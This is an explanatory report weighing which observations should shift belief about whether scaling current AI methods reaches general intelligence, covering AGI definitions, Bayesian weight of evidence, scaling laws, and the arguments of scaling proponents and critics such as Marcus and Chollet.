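# Which observations should change our minds about whether current AI methods reach general intelligence

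## What is being asked, and how an observation can count for one view over another

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could learn and do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Several AI companies say they intend to build one, and they use much the same methods. They train a large neural network on enormous amounts of text and other data, mostly made by people, and then have it practise tasks. Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. According to the scaling-suffices view, more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering will be enough to reach general intelligence. According to the missing-ingredient view, general intelligence needs a capacity or mechanism that present systems will not gain, however much they are enlarged.

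Evidence has accumulated quickly without settling the argument. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra had just completed nearly all of a test from ARC Prize, a foundation that measures how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the result as a major milestone but says the foundation does not claim the model is AGI. These positions differ partly over what "AGI" means and partly over how much a test score can show about anything beyond the test.

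### How developers build current systems

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. In pretraining, the network guesses the next word in a passage of text, and the training software adjusts the settings to make the right word a little more probable. The software repeats this across much of what people have put online. Guessing the next word of a chemistry answer requires some knowledge of chemistry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that next-word prediction demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

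Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks in mathematics, programming and other areas, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training shifts the network towards those that scored well. Much of the gain shows up in the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When the model tries an approach, catches a mistake and backtracks, it reaches correct answers more often, so training makes such chains more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents the model as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. According to Axios, the training run was the company's largest, using more than 100,000 specialised chips, and other models had a significant role in supervising it. From here on, "the current paradigm" means pretraining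 on mostly human-made data, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning and tool use.

A trained model only turns an input into an output. The software around it, called the harness, feeds it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly change a result. ARC-AGI-3, the test that Astra took, puts a player into small turn-based games without instructions. With a plain harness, in which Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote for itself, its best score was 62.7%. With a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories, ARC Prize recorded 99.9%. What the current paradigm can do therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget together.

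### Rival definitions, rival verdicts

The term has meant different things for as long as it has existed. A 1997 definition from writing on international security required a system usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes it in a short collection of definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter's definition depends only on results, not on how the system acquired its ability, so a system that had somehow memorised every office job in advance would meet it.

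*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. The domains come from a theory that psychologists derived from about a century of ability tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep acquiring new information from recent experience.

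ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, a chess champion's victories are weak evidence of general intelligence, and how quickly the champion learns a new game is better evidence.

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that these measure three separate quantities. The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against each family of definitions. The claim met the performance definition but not those based on psychological profile, learning efficiency or level of capability. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, some of which are now out of date.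 The best competition entry of 2025 had solved 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles; by November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Individual verdicts may need revising, but that would not change the observation that one system can meet one definition and fail another.

Even under a single definition of AGI, the same test scores can give different totals depending on how they are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the ten-domain framework but argues that a plain average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. It proposes a family of averages with an adjustable parameter, p. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary mean, and lower values of p penalise imbalance more. GPT-5's ten scores give 57% at p = 1 and about 49% at p = 0.5. As p approaches zero, the formula becomes a geometric mean, which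 multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's single zero, for memory storage, reduces the total to zero.

Forecasts also depend on definitions. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, attributes the gap partly to wording and partly to the need for companies to adopt a capability once it has been invented.

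In this report, general intelligence means the ability to learn and do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. This definition is loose enough that no single test could settle whether a system meets it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh goes further in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* (2026), saying that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. The choice of definition also affects what counts as evidence. For example, Astra's score on unfamiliar games bears directly on ARC Prize's definition but on only part of the ten-domain definition, and it is at best an indirect sign of economic value.

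### Four hypotheses inside two views

"Will scaling suffice?" looks like a yes-or-no question. It hides at least four positions, and they expect different things.

- **Affordable scaling:** the current paradigm reaches general intelligence at a cost that companies or governments can pay.
- **Unaffordable scaling:** it would get there in principle, but only with more computing power or data than anyone can supply.
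- **Addition:** an ingredient is missing, and developers can add it to systems of the present kind.
- **Replacement:** an ingredient is missing, and supplying it means abandoning present systems for something built on other lines.

The first two belong to the scaling-suffices view, and addition and replacement belong to the missing-ingredient view. Sarma and colleagues describe this split among the doubters. One camp expects targeted innovations to close the gap, another expects a radical departure from current methods, and their dates for AGI differ by decades.

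Cost should be considered separately, because a method can improve reliably and still be too expensive to reach general intelligence. Suppose that every halving of a model's error rate took ten times the computing power. Going from one error in ten to fewer than one in a thousand takes seven halvings, so the bill would grow ten-million-fold. Money would be the only obstacle, but unaffordable scaling would look a lot like a missing ingredient, because progress would slow and some failures would persist in each new model. A plateau is therefore only weak evidence that something is missing, since we would expect one under either hypothesis.

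A success can be ambiguous in the same way. If a model improves after its developers change how they train it or give it an external memory, someone who favours addition can say that the developers added the ingredient.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The statistician I. J. Good spent part of the Second World War breaking German naval codes with Alan Turing, and the work required a way of adding up many small clues. The rule they used is short. Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, and express belief as odds, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Then

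posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

where P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Turing called it simply the factor in favour of H; statisticians now call it the Bayes factor.

The ratio does not depend on how impressive a result is. If both views gave a spectacular result a 90% chance, the ratio is 1 and the result should change nobody's mind. Sarma and colleagues note that people on both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so a further rise does little to separate the views. For them, the informative question is whether gains carry over to new kinds of tasks. Early failures on a test can be just as uninformative, for instance when its makers selected the questions because current models get them wrong.

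*Weight of Evidence* (Good, 1985) defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so adding the weight of each clue to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. Turing measured this weight in decibans, which are ten times the base-ten logarithm of the factor. A factor of 2 is worth about 3 decibans, a factor of 10 is worth 10, and evidence against a hypothesis has a negative weight. Good estimated that one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive. Near certainty, a small change in percentage can take a lot of evidence: moving from 91% to 99% takes 10 decibans, the same as moving from 50% to 91%.

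Good's example is a die that may be loaded to show a six one time in three. Each six favours loading by 1/3 to 1/6, a factor of 2. Any other number has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with a fair one, a factor of 4/5. So each six adds about 3 decibans to the case for loading, and every other throw subtracts about 1. Single throws often mislead, and longer runs can too. If weights of evidence follow a bell curve, their standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of their average. Evidence that favours the truth by 9 decibans on average, a factor of 8, therefore favours the wrong hypothesis about 15% of the time. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, called this perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics.

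### One example, worked twice

In this example, all the numbers are invented. Someone gives the four hypotheses the probabilities in the "Before" column below, including 40% for the scaling-suffices view. A developer is about to release a larger model of the present kind, with no new mechanism. The question is whether the model will learn a set of unfamiliar games as fast as a typical adult.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of success if true | After a success | After a failure |
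|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable scaling | 30% | 0.70 | 58% | 14% |
| Unaffordable scaling | 10% | 0.30 | 8% | 11% |
| Addition | 40% | 0.25 | 28% | 47% |
| Replacement | 20% | 0.10 | 6% | 28% |

The likelihood for a whole view is the average of its two hypotheses' likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities. For scaling-suffices that is (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.6, and for missing-ingredient it is (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.2, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The ratio depends on the weights. Someone who agrees with every entry in the third column but thinks replacement is the only serious form of the missing-ingredient view would use 0.1 instead of 0.2 and get a ratio of 6. Some disagreements over how much a result proves probably arise this way.

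The model succeeds, so the person's odds triple from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67%. A month later the same model succeeds on a second set of unfamiliar games, where the person had also put its chances of success at 0.6 and 0.2. The odds triple again, to 6:1, or 86%.

That last step is a mistake because the two sets of games require much the same abilities, so anyone who has seen the first success should expect the second whichever view is right. If the chance of a second success, given the first, is 0.9 under scaling-suffices and 0.75 under missing-ingredient, the second factor is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, or 0.8 decibans instead of 4.8. The final odds are then 2.4 to 1, or 71% instead of 86%, so most of the apparent rise from 67% came from counting the same evidence twice.

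Good gives a general formula in which the weight of two pieces of evidence equals the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. If the second repeats the first, it adds nothing. For example, a juror in a criminal trial should not hold it against the defendant that he is on trial, because the reasons he was put on trial will come up again as evidence. AI news has many similar cases. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's announcement of the score and OpenAI president Brockman's belief that AGI has arrived are not three independent pieces of evidence. Good suggests imagining that the evidence had come in another order, since the total weight should be the same. This is a useful check for a reader who heard Brockman's view before the test score.

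### Success and failure both have to count

Using the table's numbers, the chance of a success before the release was 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.36. A success would raise belief in the scaling-suffices view from 40% to 67%, and a failure would lower it to 25%. The average of these results, weighted by their chances, is 0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25% = 40%, the same as the starting belief. Yudkowsky (2007) calls this rule "Conservation of Expected Evidence": P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E). If seeing E would raise belief in H, failing to see it must lower that belief. If E is likely, the possible rise is smaller than the possible fall. Someone already 95% sure of a view can gain at most five percentage points of confidence when the expected happens, but can lose much more when it does not.

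Yudkowsky's example of a violation comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. In these trials, a bad life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good life, because witches were thought to take care to seem virtuous. Someone who watched a single trial saw only one of these arguments and might have found it reasonable.

Both sides of the AI debate can fit any result to their own view. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces this habit to unstated beliefs about what intelligence is. Researchers who regard intelligence as a single universal capacity tend to read smooth improvement with scale as convergence on AGI, and failures as engineering problems that more scale or data will fix. Researchers who regard it as many separate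 capacities read the same improvement as optimisation for particular benchmarks, and the same failures as signs of a fundamental mismatch. Either reading may be right, but people who can explain every outcome have not assigned likelihoods to the outcomes under each view, so they cannot learn from what they observe.

The remedy is to write the likelihoods down before the result is known, because afterwards whatever happened seems to have been probable all along. ARC Prize offers a decent example. By its own account, it expected before launching ARC-AGI-3 that efficiency would still separate people from AI. A model might finish a game, but it would need many more moves to work it out. Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Because the expectation was specific, its failure counts as evidence. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not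 prove AGI, so it was not changing the rules when it declined to declare AGI in September. Still, it designed the series to measure the remaining gap between AI and general intelligence. If low scores indicated a wide gap, high scores must indicate a narrower one, and ARC Prize accepts this when it calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation.

Under these rules, a vague hypothesis loses ground to a specific one that predicts correctly. Suppose a test score will land in one of ten bands. A forecaster who says only that progress will be uneven has ruled nothing out, and so gives each band a probability of roughly 0.1. A second forecaster makes a bolder prediction, giving the top band 0.7 and each of the others about 0.03. If the score lands in the top band, the result favors the bold hypothesis by 7 to 1, however well it seems to fit the word "uneven" in hindsight. If the score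 lands anywhere else, the result favors the vague hypothesis by about 3 to 1. Next year's models can't refute "scaling will work eventually" or "something will always be lacking", and for that reason they can't provide much support for either claim.

Conservation of expected evidence also applies to a person's beliefs over time, so we can use it to check roughly whether forecasters revise their dates by too much. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people who grow more worried about AI each time they try an impressive new model. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they could have predicted both the model and their own reaction, they should have been more worried beforehand.

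### Ranges, marked as judgements

Figures like 0.6 or 0.2 have to be estimated by judgment. Good considered most weights of evidence in a trial very imprecise. He proposed treating each as a spread around a central value, and setting the spread by asking the judge for quartiles, the two points that enclose the middle half of the plausible values. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) likewise urges analysts of AI risk not to rely on single probabilities alone when they have little data.

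The discussion of each body of evidence below therefore ends with a rough range for the likelihood ratio of the scaling-suffices view to the missing-ingredient view. Each range is marked as a judgement and given with reasons. A ratio above 1 favours scaling-suffices, and a ratio below 1 favours missing-ingredient. If a range includes values on both sides of 1, it is unclear which view the evidence favours, however striking that evidence is. A reader who disagrees with a range can substitute another and redo the calculation.

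Multiplying two independent judgements of "2 to 8" gives a narrower range than "4 to 64", because both are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the ranges are quartiles on Good's bell curve, the product is about 6 to 42. But the evidence here is rarely independent, because the same few models produce the results in puzzles, mathematics and long projects. The ratio for each new body of evidence must therefore measure how much more probable the result was under one view than under the other, given the earlier results.

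## The case that scaling current methods is enough, and what it predicts

The view that scaling is enough started as a reading of AI's history. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, set it out in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). For 70 years, he argued, researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but the breakthroughs came from simpler methods that used far more computation. In chess, deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, outdoing programs that encoded human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that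 developers should build in only general methods for finding knowledge, chiefly search and learning, because these can use as much computation as anyone supplies.

The essay supports general methods, but not necessarily today's. Somebody had to invent learning by self-play before more computation could improve it. Sutton also wanted agents "that can discover like we can", whereas a model trained on human writing starts from what people have already discovered. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2025 and thought he was sceptical of language models. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel (2026) paraphrases the objection that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

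### Scaling laws

In January 2020 the argument acquired numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of prediction error. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, take minus the logarithm of that probability, and average over the text. When neither model size nor data held the training back, loss followed a power law:

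L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. Loss also followed power laws in the number of parameters (the network's adjustable settings) and in the amount of text, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss only slightly.

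With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, about a million. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. At that rate a million-fold increase takes ten years, though better algorithms shorten the wait. These returns are poor but predictable, so a company can estimate what a larger model will achieve before paying for it.

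Two years later, researchers at DeepMind corrected the recipe. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on a bigger network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that network size and the amount of text should grow in step. The earlier team had used the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and most of its networks were small. As a check, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. It clearly beat Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that had used the same compute on about a quarter of the text. Their formula is

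L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. Loss therefore cannot keep halving, as Kaplan and colleagues had also recognised, and the million-fold calculation holds only well above that floor.

It remains unclear why loss falls as a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute between the two widened. The curves predict the next model's loss well, but they are much less reliable for a model a million times larger.

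### From predicting text to understanding it

Between those two papers, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had expected the returns from scaling to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not faded at GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 could also do a task such as unscrambling anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without training for that task. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) concluded that once developers have an architecture that scales, larger networks trained on varied data will behave in ever more sophisticated ways, because sophistication becomes the easiest way to do well on all of the data.

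Gwern explained how next-word prediction could lead to general intelligence by describing what a model learns as its error falls. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together takes it below 3. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the model's output sounds human for a few sentences. People score about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model needs harder skills, such as keeping track of who in a story is dead or knowing that ice cream does not melt in a freezer. Each of these skills barely lowers the average error. For example, always choosing the right pronoun, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character. Memorising helps early in training, but no network can store every sum on the internet, so eventually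 the most compact way to predict sums is to do arithmetic.

Gwern had initially doubted this. He thought it might take more text than exists or impossibly large networks, or that models might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3's results changed his mind. He calculated that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. If so, the loss fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 2.3 nats to 1.73. If anything, this helps his case, since a smaller gain in prediction brought the same new abilities.

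Falling loss does not logically imply general intelligence. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021), the blogger nostalgebraist divided the enthusiasts' argument into four claims: loss will keep falling, it may fall all the way to the floor, a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, and those abilities will arrive fast enough to matter. He accepted all but the last. The abilities people care about might appear only when loss is very close to the floor, at a level no affordable model would reach. This is another form of the unaffordable-scaling hypothesis. Loss is an average, so a formula for it doesn't predict when particular skills will appear. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on language tasks. Finally, a fixed network could predict text extremely well and still retain nothing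 from one day's work to the next.

Nostalgebraist also predicted that larger language models would be smart only in the ways GPT-2 already was. That looks like a bad forecast now that Astra has worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. However, Astra's training included reinforcement learning, and his argument was only about language modelling.

Today's proponents treat text prediction as one useful objective among several. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 and called "The Big Blob of Compute". Under this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little, and progress depends on compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at scale, and enough numerical stability for the rest to function. Reinforcement learning provides another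 such objective, and Amodei said his company sees scores rise with the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of tasks. He expects it to repeat the history of pretraining, in which GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalised poorly, and GPT-2 did better after training on a broad sample of the web. He gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main technical doubt concerned work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel. Amodei sells these systems, which is a reason to trust his confidence less, but he also sees training results that outsiders do not.

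### Barriers that gave way

Proponents of scaling rely heavily on a track record. Critics have repeatedly named something that neural networks would need a new idea to do, and a later network has done it.

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a set of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly, and concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reports in *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) that he gave nine of them to a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried similar prompts to check that OpenAI had not simply patched the published ones. The original GPT-3 had failed another set of prompts from Marcus and a co-author. In one, someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued the story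 with the drinker dying. The later version scored 4.5 out of 6 on that set.

*What does it mean when an AI fails?* (Marcus, 2022) calls the argument true as far as it goes. Marcus thought AI had become more likely to answer any given question correctly but still had the same underlying defect, the lack of a model of the world. He offered to bet that he could find plenty of new failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to find them. Alexander also conceded that the repaired failures did not prove Marcus wrong, since a programmer could fix any particular failure in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, without giving it anything like a mind.

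That concession limits the record's value as evidence, because critics choose examples that the current model narrowly fails, and the next model will probably handle many of them whichever view is right. It is also unclear whether the improvement came from size. Marcus thought the later model was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on human ratings of its answers, and Alexander now lists that technique among the field's landmark discoveries.

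The original failures were weak evidence too, as Alexander argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). He compared GPT-3's roughly 100 billion parameters with perhaps 100 trillion for the human brain, though he called the brain figure irresponsible. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. A gap that small makes it hard to infer that GPT-3 lacked a faculty the child had. Even so, Alexander gave only a 40% chance that the first AGI would involve no further paradigm shift. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus answered "Probably so."

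Coding agents, which write and test software on their own, are a striking recent case. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that in October 2025 much of the industry thought AI would not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or gained a major new capacity, such as continual learning. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Karpathy had changed his mind, and tens of thousands of programmers were leaving agents to do substantial projects. Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning or on world models (internal models of how things behave). The best explanation he knew of for the agents' improvement was that more data, compute and reinforcement learning had made errors at each step rarer.

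A steady decline in errors could look like a sudden improvement. If a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%. A gain like that can turn an unreliable tool into a useful one within a single release. METR has measured a corresponding rise in the length of tasks that models can complete.

But coding may have been an unusually easy barrier to get past. Patel suggested to Amodei that a codebase works as an external memory, because a model can read in minutes much of what a new employee would learn over months, and that few other jobs keep such a complete written record. Programs can also check code automatically, and companies had made coding agents a priority. So the episode is strong evidence against the claim that useful coding agents need continual learning, but only mild evidence against the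 claim that general intelligence does. Wiblin himself thinks messy work without clear feedback is the main thing models still do badly.

We judge that the record of overcome obstacles favours the view that scaling is enough by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The factor is above 1 because critics named specific obstacles in advance, and much the same methods overcame several of them. It is not higher because proponents compile the lists of obstacles and naturally include the ones that were overcome.

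### Extrapolating through a change of paradigm

Alexander has since argued that the dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how long the missing idea would take to find. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted t years will probably last about t more. A common version puts the chance of it lasting more than r further years at t/(t + r). The transformer, the network design behind current language models, is nine years old, so the formula gives an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

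He adds that a new method could start at large scale because the computing power now exists. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up. If language models stalled, companies would spend a few months trying ideas that researchers had already proposed, and progress would resume where it had stopped. He therefore recommends extrapolating from the present trend whether or not language models themselves reach general intelligence.

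The argument weakens the inference from "something is missing" to "AGI is far off". But the formula that gives a 25% chance of the next big idea arriving within three years also gives a 25% chance that it takes more than 27, or more than 48 for an advance on the scale of deep learning. Alexander thinks these waits are too long, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI is beginning to help them. That is reasonable, but his list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. A shortage of computing power may explain much of that gap, but the gap is still a poor precedent for a delay of a few months. The calculation is also about when the next big idea will arrive, and that idea may not be the one AGI requires.

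The argument assumes that scaling is not enough and is meant to show that this hardly changes the date, so it can't support the claim that scaling is enough. It also weakens one of the proponents' favourite pieces of evidence, the unbroken trend. If companies could replace a failing method so quickly that the trend never broke, people who expect developers to add a missing ingredient should also expect an unbroken trend, and observing one would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

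### What the view predicts and forbids

The scaling-suffices view does not rule out any particular failure in any particular model. It makes claims about how failures change as compute, data and training grow:

- Loss on fresh text should keep falling smoothly towards the floor when compute and data grow together. A lasting plateau well above the floor, which neither more data nor better training could shift, would count against the view.
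- Elementary mistakes about quantities, objects and causes should become rarer with each generation, on newly written questions as well as published ones. Gains confined to published questions would suggest memorisation.
- Training on a wider range of tasks should improve performance on tasks outside that range, including those with no automatic check. The view would lose much of its support if every new skill continued to need its own practice environment.
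- Models should become able to finish longer jobs as their error rate per step falls, even without a new kind of memory.
- Larger models with room for longer inputs should learn more from the same experience on the job. If they never got better at this, the view would be in serious trouble, because people rely on such learning in almost every occupation.
- The heaviest evidence against the view would be a skill that ordinary adults acquire and that stays at the same low level in models while training compute grows a hundredfold or more, despite ample data and a determined effort to train it. Slow improvement would not be enough, since unaffordable scaling also predicts that. Long-term memory is an obvious place to look.

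## The case that something is missing, and what each version predicts

In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* (2025). But the doubters disagree about what is missing. Someone who thinks models need symbolic rules expects different failures from someone who thinks they need years of video, so a result that counts against one view may fit the other.

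Some doubters don't name a missing ingredient. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave scaling alone virtually no chance of leading to AGI, mainly because they distrusted extrapolation from past progress. Like nostalgebraist, they noted that scaling laws do not forecast particular abilities. If models can do little beyond what their training data contains, more data will stop helping once it no longer adds new tasks. Developers were also running short of good text. And a trend can end without warning, as the rise in processor clock speeds did in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases weren't worth the cost.

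The point about data supports the view that scaling is unaffordable as much as the view that an ingredient is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that self-play, the method that mastered Go, would produce large gains in only a few other domains, though they thought programming might be one. That was a reasonable guess about coding agents. Since then they have argued mainly that AI is a normal technology, whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. This claim about adoption could be true whichever view of scaling is right.

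### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has worked out his objection in the most detail. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. A developer can produce skill without intelligence by programming the solution or supplying enough training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that responds to each new situation with the stored response to the most similar one on record. Unlimited recordings of one video game would make the table superb at that game but no better at any other. He thought the deep learning of 2019 was much like this table, because it generalised only to situations close to its examples and so needed a dense sample of everything it would encounter.

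This strategy should fail on ARC puzzles. The solver sees about three pairs of small coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle is different. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach them.

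Five years later he helped launch a million-dollar prize for solving ARC. In Patel's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he said that language models hold a large store of small programs. Given a school maths problem, a model fetches a program that fits and puts in the new numbers. When no stored program fits, a person can build one from pieces, but a model cannot. Scaling, he argued, enlarges the store without adding this ability. His evidence was a small model that scored 35% on ARC when it kept training during the test on each puzzle's examples. Without that training, he said, such models scored 1% or 2%.

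When Patel asked Chollet what would change his mind, Chollet said he would need a critical mass of cases in which a model met a task that was truly new relative to its training data and adapted on the fly. A high ARC score would not be enough, because the developers might have trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. The condition is fair, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so a sceptic can always suspect that the task was not new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the game-based test, sets a more definite condition. To beat the test, a system must complete private games it has not seen before in as few moves as people take. Whether GPT-6 Astra has done so depends on which of ARC Prize's harnesses counts.

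According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks that scaling up pretraining failed on ARC and that scores rose only when systems began to adapt themselves during the test, so he does not regard the progress as a defeat. If he is right, developers have added at least part of what was missing. Aguilera Briones worries instead that ARC may measure an aptitude for one kind of puzzle. If so, both the high scores and the earlier low scores that made ARC famous show less than they seem to. Chollet himself warned in 2019 that his claims about what solving ARC would imply "may well prove fully incorrect", particularly if the puzzles turned out to have shortcuts.

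### Symbols and explicit models

Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbols. A symbolic rule such as "add x and y" works for every pair of numbers, because x and y can stand for anything. A network that learns addition from examples may follow the rule near those examples but depart from it elsewhere. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Marcus's position as a call to join systematic compositional structure to learned representations, which he doubts data alone can do. He also thinks current systems lack an explicit model of the world, which would keep a record of the people and things in a situation and update it as they changed.

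More data gives a model more closely spaced examples, but on this view the model never learns a rule from them. Models should therefore keep making mistakes on questions that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. Marcus's 2022 offer to find new failures in GPT-4 applied this prediction, but the test was too easy to pass, because a determined questioner could find plenty of failures in a person too. A more informative test would be to write new questions that nearly all adults get right and count how often each generation of models gets them wrong.

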